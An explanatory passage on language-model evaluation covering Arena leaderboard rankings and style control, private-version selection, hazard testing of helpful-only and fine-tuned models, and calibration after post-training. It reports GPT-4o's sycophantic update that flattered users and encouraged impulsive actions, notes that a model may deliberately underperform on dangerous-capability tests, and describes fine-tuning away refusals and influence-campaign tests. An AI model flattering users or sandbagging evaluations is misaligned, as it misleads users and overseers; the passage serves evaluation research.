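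Whether Meta broke a rule is less clear. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. However, LMSYS (2024) had published a policy a year earlier that limited the public leaderboard to models other people could use, and an unreleased version doesn't obviously qualify. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the uneven results on other companies' unfinished installations of the model. That may explain some bad results elsewhere, but the two leaderboard entries were different models.

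The fall of 30 places doesn't mean that the released version was 30 places less capable. Scores on the leaderboard are often very close, and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. On an index of seven standard tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, the released Maverick scored 49, just behind GPT-4o at 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (Format affected that index too. The smaller Llama 4 Scout rose from 36 to 43 after the firm began accepting answers worded "The best answer is A".)

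The two versions presumably share a base model, so post-training would account for the whole difference in votes. Both had been through preference optimisation, so they probably differed in how far Meta had tuned them towards voters' tastes.

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that

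P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but it compares a model with a benchmark instead of a rival model. Arena estimates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, the gap between their strengths is ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575. Arena converts strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a gap of 0.575 becomes 100 points.

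The model also predicts results for pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the gap between A and C is 1.15, and A should beat C 76% of the time. These predictions require that people's preferences add up in this way and that a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other.

### Adding terms for length and formatting

In August 2024, many people wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds four terms to the formula:

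P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature, either length in tokens or the number of headings, lists or pieces of bold text. For length, z is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum, then standardized. Before standardizing, a 20-token difference gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The coefficients γ, estimated together with the models' strengths, show how strongly each feature goes with winning. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

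The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose again that A beats B 64% of the time, a gap of 0.575 in log-odds, and that A usually writes longer answers. If the length term accounts for 0.40 of the gap, the remaining 0.175 corresponds to a win rate of σ(0.175), or 54%. Adjusting for length reduces A's lead from 100 points to 30.

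This doesn't prove that length won A the other 70 points. Voters choose between whole answers, and a longer one may be better because, for example, it explains each step of a calculation. If half of the 0.40 came from better content, the fair gap would be 0.375 and the fair win rate 59%. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, and its coefficients show how it arises. When length was left out of the formula, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, because long answers tend to contain more lists. The higher figure included part of the effect of length, and the coefficient for length may likewise include the effect of quality that nobody measured.

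Style control can also remove too little, since it doesn't adjust for tone, emoticons or flattery. With it, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain a small part of the difference between the two versions. The rest could come from a friendlier manner or better answers, and the adjusted votes don't show which. A randomised trial, for instance one that showed voters the same content at different lengths, would provide much stronger evidence about style. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such trials.

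The effect of style also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style affected votes differently on answers with web search, so Arena returned that leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases, with a separate term for each. In votes collected during ordinary chats, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

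### Judge models and length-controlled win rates

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often ask a judge model to choose instead. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Its *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long, so that models don't gain by writing more. As in style control, a regression estimates the effect of length on the judge's choices, and the length difference is then set to zero. In the example above, the raw win rate would be 64% and the length-controlled rate 54%.

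AlpacaEval's length term is tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between two answers and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The function levels off at 1, so extra length eventually has little effect on the adjustment. An answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96, and one three standard deviations longer gets 0.995. Unlike Arena's term, AlpacaEval's treats a 40-token answer against a 20-token one the same as 520 tokens against 500. The objection about cause applies equally to both terms, because a judge may prefer a longer answer for good reasons.

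The choice of opponent also affects win rates. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained base models on rankings of five answers, using several methods. They then compared each trained model with its own base version, so any gain must come from the training. GPT-4.1-mini judged the models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. The table gives win rates in per cent for their best method overall (f-RPO-TV), a recent rival and a version of direct preference optimisation adapted to rankings (PL-DPO).

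| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO-TV | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| PL-DPO | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

The percentages are comparable only within a column, because each column has a different opponent. Llama 3B's 94.8% therefore doesn't show that it is better than Llama 8B. With 805 instructions, the standard error is up to 1.8 points, so two of the three methods made no detectable difference to Llama 8B's score.

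A base model is also easy to beat, because it tends to repeat itself and not stop. A high win rate against one may therefore mean that a model learned to finish its answers or to write longer ones. Controlling for length could help check the second possibility. The preferences didn't come directly from people, since a reward model had ranked the training answers.

Haldar and colleagues also measured preference without asking the models to write anything, by ranking five fixed answers by the probability per token that a model gave them. A base Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters ranked the answer that the reward model scored highest first 23.9% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. The most successful training raised this to 28.9%, so the model's probabilities were still a poor guide to which answer the reward model scored highest.

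### Picking the best of many private versions

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried on voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several data sources covering 2 million votes and 243 models. It found 27 unnamed Meta models on the site shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Developers could see the scores in private and release only the version that did best. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

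Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If measured scores vary around the same average with a standard deviation of s, the best of 10 will be about 1.5s above that average, and the best of 27 about 2s. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent simulated gains. A gain of about 100 points from 10 versions implies an s of about 65 points, while a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions implies an s of about 27.

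LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for equally strong versions. A rating from 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 such ratings would be about 14 points too high.

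Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B on the live site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the two copies' margins of error, about 20 points each, overlap. That is correct, but a developer gains from such random differences by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

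New votes correct for luck but not for real differences in how much people like each version. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing because it helps developers find their best model. The argument holds if "best" means the one voters prefer. But a developer who picks from 27 versions by votes also selects for whatever style wins votes, so the resulting score is a weaker measure of capability than a score from a single entry would be.

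The two sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the votes and prompts. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model, so the result doesn't show the same gain in human votes. The result is still good evidence that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style requests without improving much elsewhere.

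LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disagree about open models' share of the data, mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena rejects a figure of about 9% and puts the share at 40.9%. The 9% figure counts only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% that Singh and colleagues give for models with downloadable weights brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

### How the leaderboard works now

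The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* would not allow an entry like the experimental Maverick. A developer who wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

Developers may still test several versions in private and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Since September 2025, Arena has instead marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. The new votes can correct a score that was high by chance, but developers can still choose the version whose style voters prefer.

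In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Software extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check on the web, and search agents estimate how likely each one is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. A single set of ratings then has to fit both kinds of result by minimising

(1 − w) · (loss on human votes) + w · (loss on factual comparisons)

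The default weight w is 25%. An answer with no checkable claims never loses the factual comparison. A model could therefore do well on that comparison by refusing every request, but it would lose the human votes.

Arena checked over 2 million claims. Answers to ordinary text requests averaged five claims, of which 87% were true. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain a false claim. Most of the models people liked best lost points as the weight on factual accuracy rose. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Votes and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, so a high place in the ordinary ranking is little evidence that a model's claims are true.

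### When users approved of a worse model

OpenAI had a similar problem in its own testing in the same month as the Llama 4 release. It released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025, OpenAI reported that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

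The update generally did well in offline tests, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update based on the favourable results. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

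Users often can't tell from one pleasant answer that a model would have agreed with the opposite view too. Collecting more such votes would have measured approval more precisely without revealing this fault. A test for it could ask the same question with different opinions attached and count how often the model's answer changes to match the opinion.

Stating even a harmless preference about the answer can make a model less accurate. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a stated preference, such as a wish for brevity. It measured the *breakage rate*, the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the preference and wrongly with it. The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B and 26% for Mistral 7B. On questions that need careful reasoning, a request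 for a short answer could remove necessary steps.

The breakage rate probably overstates the damage. It counts only questions that the model got right without the preference and wrong with it, so it leaves out any that the preference helped with. Almost any change to a prompt will also alter some answers. The experiment tested preferences stated in a prompt, not training on preferences, but one result hints at the effect of such training. Janus, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on preference data, followed the stated preferences less often than the original.

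A remedy that Okite and colleagues tested supports the idea that the preference causes some of the harm. One model call answers the question without access to the preference, and a second adapts that answer to the preference. The share of questions with a wrong answer or an ignored preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama 3 70B and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral 8x7B.

Training can also trade adherence for preference, as it did when Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward to their training on checkable requirements.

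### Where preference is the right measure

Chat products are meant to be useful to people, so it is reasonable to optimise for what people prefer. Arena argues that good formatting and clear prose are part of a good answer. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also defends keeping votes in the combined score. Many people would prefer a long, helpful answer that is 90% true to a very short one that is entirely true, unless the stakes were extremely high.

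This defence is convincing where users can judge the result themselves. Votes work well for choosing between two equally accurate versions of an assistant, or between drafts of a speech, and no answer key could replace them there. Style control is unnecessary here, because a company choosing a product wants to know which answers people like, including their style. Even then, a single vote measures a first impression, and the GPT-4o update shows that people can initially like a model that is bad for them over time.

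Human votes are a poor way to compare base models or to find out whether training added an ability, because a change in answer style can move a model many places on the leaderboard. They also matter little when another program will read the output. They are riskiest when users rely on a model because they lack the knowledge to check its answers. In Arena's fact-checking, answers were least accurate in law and government, where a confident error could be harmful and few voters would notice it.

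## Testing for dangerous abilities when the released model refuses

Votes and refusal rates describe how the released model behaves, but they don't measure what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. Evaluators test this with hazard tests, which measure abilities such as answering questions about biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. A model that refuses every question scores zero whether or not it knows the answers. Any dangerous ability it has becomes available if the safeguards fail or the developer publishes the weights.

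Open-weight models make the problem worse, because anyone can train them further and the developer can't take them back. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open models had estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, the researchers tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

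### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they adapted a near-final copy of gpt-oss. They trained one version, called helpful-only, further just to stop it refusing. They also trained others in biology or cybersecurity and gave them tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

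Comparing these versions separates refusal from inability. If the helpful-only version outscores the released model, refusals were lowering the released model's score. Any further gain in a specialised version comes from the extra training or the tools. METR reviewed the method before the release and asked OpenAI to specify which failures came from refusal and which from a lack of capability (METR, 2025). OpenAI then published results for the helpful-only version.

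The study used the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy as its standard. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its reasoning model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so an adapted gpt-oss that did worse than o3 would presumably be below it too. The researchers used a helpful-only o3 for biology and the ordinary o3 for cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. In biology, they also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

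### What the adapted models could do

One biology test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the adapted model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have badly underestimated its knowledge.

| Biology test | Adapted gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
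|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | About equal to all three |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The adapted model still did worse than human experts on both protocol tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and using a browser, so the specialist training probably added little knowledge.

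The released model never refused cybersecurity tasks, so helpful-only training had no hidden ability to uncover. Specialist training slightly raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error. All versions scored below o3. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

Repeated attempts helped more. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would risk detection by doing so against a live system.

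### The decision to release gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject, even after adaptation. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI released the weights, and the researchers describe the added risk as small.

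The comparison with other open models supports this fairly well. The researchers adapted gpt-oss but not its rivals, so the results probably overstate how far ahead it was. But they warn against relying only on such comparisons, because several releases could each add a little ability and together reach a dangerous level.

The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High is harder to check. o3 had already beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the conclusion depended largely on the fourth, which asks models to find errors in lab protocols. An early version of that test overstated scores, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. But OpenAI didn't publish the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, without saying what they were. Outsiders can therefore see most of the evidence but not the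 thresholds OpenAI judged it against. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine by its own count and eight by METR's.

The results are also lower bounds, like other measurements of capability. The researchers had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try further pretraining, which might have added knowledge. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but this made no visible difference. o4-mini, which was pretrained on about twice as much biology, did about equally well on biology tests once the researchers had removed its refusals too.

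The study's comparison with o3 is well out of date. In August 2025, the researchers considered every model they had tested to be well below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against the next threshold, Critical. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

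### Which version developers test

Closed models also have hidden abilities, and system cards in 2026 often use several versions of one model to measure them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. During post-training, both learned to refuse some requests. A helpful-only version lacks the extra filters and most of the learned refusals. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic matched versions to questions as follows.

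| Question | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Can the model help people make known biological or chemical weapons? | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version |
| Can it model and design biological sequences as well as specialists? | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| How well can it exploit software flaws? | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off |
| Can it run a deceptive influence campaign? | Helpful-only version |
| Does it refuse malicious coding tasks? | Final model without the extra filters |
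| Can instructions hidden in web pages or emails hijack it? | Fable 5.1, including its hand-offs to an older model |

In the influence-campaign test, the model had to run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks on artificial social networks, in one case to discourage people from voting and in the other to inflame social divisions. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for the helpful-only version of its predecessor, Mythos 5. The fully trained versions of both models refused to take part, so testing only those versions would have missed the increase.

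Anthropic called even the high scores inconclusive about whether the model had crossed the company's upper threshold for manipulation. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate ability levels near the threshold. The test also used targets simulated by Claude, and success with them may not carry over to people.

Tests of helpful-only versions can also underestimate ability. Anthropic's version still refused or underperformed on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, and it may have been more prone to overconfident guesses than the final model. A model may also deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capability test.

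Without a helpful-only version, evaluators can leave refused questions out of the score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 36% and its refusal-corrected score is 60%. If it had answered all 100, it could have scored anywhere from 36% to 76%. The correction works well when refusals are rare, but if the model refuses every question, there is nothing left to score.

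xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers responses to malicious requests and dual-use capabilities in separate sections, and Meta's safety report on Muse Spark (2026) does much the same.

### Why a base model is a poor substitute

Base models have had no safety training, but Kissane and colleagues found that they still refuse some harmful requests. They also lack many of the skills that an attacker would use, so a base model is not a reliable substitute for a helpful-only model.

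Most of gpt-oss's failures on cybersecurity tasks came from general weaknesses. The model managed its time badly, misused tools, ignored hints and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Base models are usually worse at this kind of work. In the software tests by Qin and colleagues, MiMo's base model ended runs without changing any code far more often than the final version did. If a base model fails a hacking task, the cause may be poor agent skills rather than ignorance about attacks.

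An attacker with the final model's weights would remove only the refusals and keep the agent skills the model has after post-training. The danger is the same whether post-training created those skills or brought them out. Base models are better suited to tests of knowledge, which don't require agent skills.

### Ability without safeguards and risk in use

One view is that risk assessments should be based on what a model can do without safeguards, because safeguards can fail. Attackers can trick a model into answering or steal its weights, and developers sometimes switch filters off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Because the chats were with contractors rather than the general public, they are evidence of a missing safeguard, not of misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that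 Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not think the model crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

The other view is that people use the deployed system, which includes its safeguards. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request about cyberattacks, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, as it did for Fable 5. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable gives the public no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does, although the underlying model is much stronger. Judging Fable by Mythos's scores would overstate the help ordinary users can get. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer the newer Fable to everyone because of these safeguards.

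Testing a helpful-only version and testing the deployed system are both useful, because the first measures how often the model can complete a dangerous task and the second measures how often the safeguards hold. Suppose the helpful-only version completes a dangerous task in 70% of attempts, and the deployed safeguards stop 99% of attempts. An attempt on the deployed system then succeeds 0.7% of the time (0.70 × 0.01). If the weights were public, an attacker could remove the safeguards and succeed 70% of the time. Even with the safeguards in place, 100 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, and an attacker who found a reliable way past the safeguards could keep using it.

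Safeguards also have layers, which may need separate tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task in which the model tries to get around companies' safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The model variants used the same checkpoint with different safeguards.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards (helpful-only) | 0% |
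| Outer filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Outer filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

The helpful-only variant scored 69.8% on the task, so the model had the ability. The production variants refused everything, so the deployed system looked safe. Neither result showed that the model itself had almost stopped refusing, which left the outer filters as nearly the only protection. SecureBio found this only by turning off the filters while leaving the model's own training in place. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem.

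Tests of deployed systems can find weaknesses that helpful-only tests can't. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the safeguarded launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task, on which the helpful-only version had set a new record. But on a broader set of biology prompts, the released system answered 99% of the safe ones and refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best systems refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts, so the released system's safeguards were too permissive, at least by that test.

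Which version to test also depends on who might misuse the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes dangerous-capability tests as measuring what a model can enable "a particular actor" to accomplish. A member of the public gets Fable, a vetted laboratory may get Mythos, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biology evaluations have mostly covered the standard public version and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. A low score for the public version is weak evidence about the risk from those programmes.

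Results for deployed systems also go out of date when developers adjust the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce needless refusals. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of harmless biology prompts one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. SecureBio now retests regularly with the same prompts because launch-day results can't show such changes.

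## The same model tested before and after post-training

Running the same tests on a model before and after post-training shows which scores the training changed. OpenAI published early comparisons like this for GPT-3 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. In both, some measures improved while others stayed level or got worse.

### InstructGPT's gains and losses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from it. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. The contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

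But scores fell on several public benchmarks, a drop the researchers call an *alignment tax*. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | InstructGPT, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | InstructGPT, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
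| SQuADv2 (reading) | 64.3 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.1 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 |

The size of the alignment tax depends on the prompt. InstructGPT lost 12 points on DROP when the prompt had no examples but only 2 when it did, and its loss on SQuADv2 disappeared with examples. Both tests score how far the words of an answer overlap with a reference answer, so they penalise a correct answer in a full sentence. If the model gives a two-word reference answer within an eight-word sentence, precision is 25%, recall is 100%, and the score (their harmonic mean) is 40%. Much of the apparent loss in reading ability was therefore probably a change in how the model phrased its answers. The loss in translation looks more real, since 3 of the 5 points remained when the prompt had examples.

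These scores are also higher because Ouyang and colleagues kept training InstructGPT on some of the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. A version trained without that text lost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation even with examples in the prompt, which a change of format can't easily explain. In tests on the smallest model, a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the losses, even at 100 times its usual strength. The contractors liked the two versions about equally, so preference scores alone would not have revealed the losses.

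### GPT-4's equal exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The prompts included solved questions with explanations, which made the comparison fairer by showing the base model how to answer. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. That conclusion is convincing for GPT-4, although similar averages can hide gains on some exams and losses on others. It doesn't apply to later models with much heavier reinforcement learning, such as o1, which scored far above GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss.

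Other measures changed a great deal. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training improved its score a lot. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the post-training data contained the test questions. Post-training also significantly worsened the model's *calibration*, meaning how well its confidence matched its chance of being right.

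### Measuring calibration

A calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 80%. To measure this, evaluators usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in that bin. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), then answers 40 with 70% confidence and gets 20 right (50%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

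A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) points out that a model can get a perfect ECE by always reporting its average accuracy. In the example, the model would report 74% confidence in every answer, which never helps a user spot a likely mistake. The *Brier score* can reveal this problem because it is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The original model scores 0.172, while the model that always reports 74% scores 0.192 despite its better ECE.

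### Whether base models are still better calibrated

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the GPT-4 comparison on six open-weight models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured its confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters. They tested the tuned models with and without a chat template to separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format.

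| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, with chat template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
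| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.158, of which 0.131 came from the training and the rest from the chat template. The paper describes averaging over all four options, but its largest values are too high for that method and fit a calculation on the chosen answer alone. If ECE was calculated that way, Gemma 3 4B was almost completely certain of every answer it chose, since a model that is always 100% confident and right 58% of the time has an ECE of 0.42. The comparison between base and tuned models is valid under either calculation.

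When a model answers in its own words, the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to its confidence, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If seven of ten samples mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. By this measure too, base models were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence, while post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated.

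Their explanation is based on the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60%. Lowering the probability of its favourite answers there would reduce its loss, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. This correction is possible only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. It usually can't when it reasons step by step, and consistent with this, the base models were no longer reliably calibrated when they reasoned first. The calibration advantage of base models is therefore well supported for short answers but not for the long reasoning that current assistants rely on.

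Researchers disagree about which part of post-training damages calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that supervised instruction tuning damaged it significantly and that reinforcement learning from human feedback then made little difference. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the damage to reinforcement learning. The studies used different models and definitions of confidence, so both could be right about what they measured. At least part of the damage from supervised training seems avoidable. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reduced it by training models to assign slightly less than 100% probability to each target token, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

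*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to what developers measure. Most benchmarks give zero points for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so training for a higher score encourages confident guesses.

Asking an assistant how sure it is may not solve the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence ChatGPT and GPT-4 expressed in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six tuned models for a percentage, ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71, compared with 0.17 to 0.52 for the base models. This test was harsher because the models had to rate all four options separately, and three of them are always wrong. A model that gave every option 95% would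 have an ECE of 0.70, so the worst results suggest that some models endorse almost any answer. Presenting an answer as the user's rather than the model's own lowered the models' confidence by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the question was asked, and improved calibration.

### What CapTrack measures

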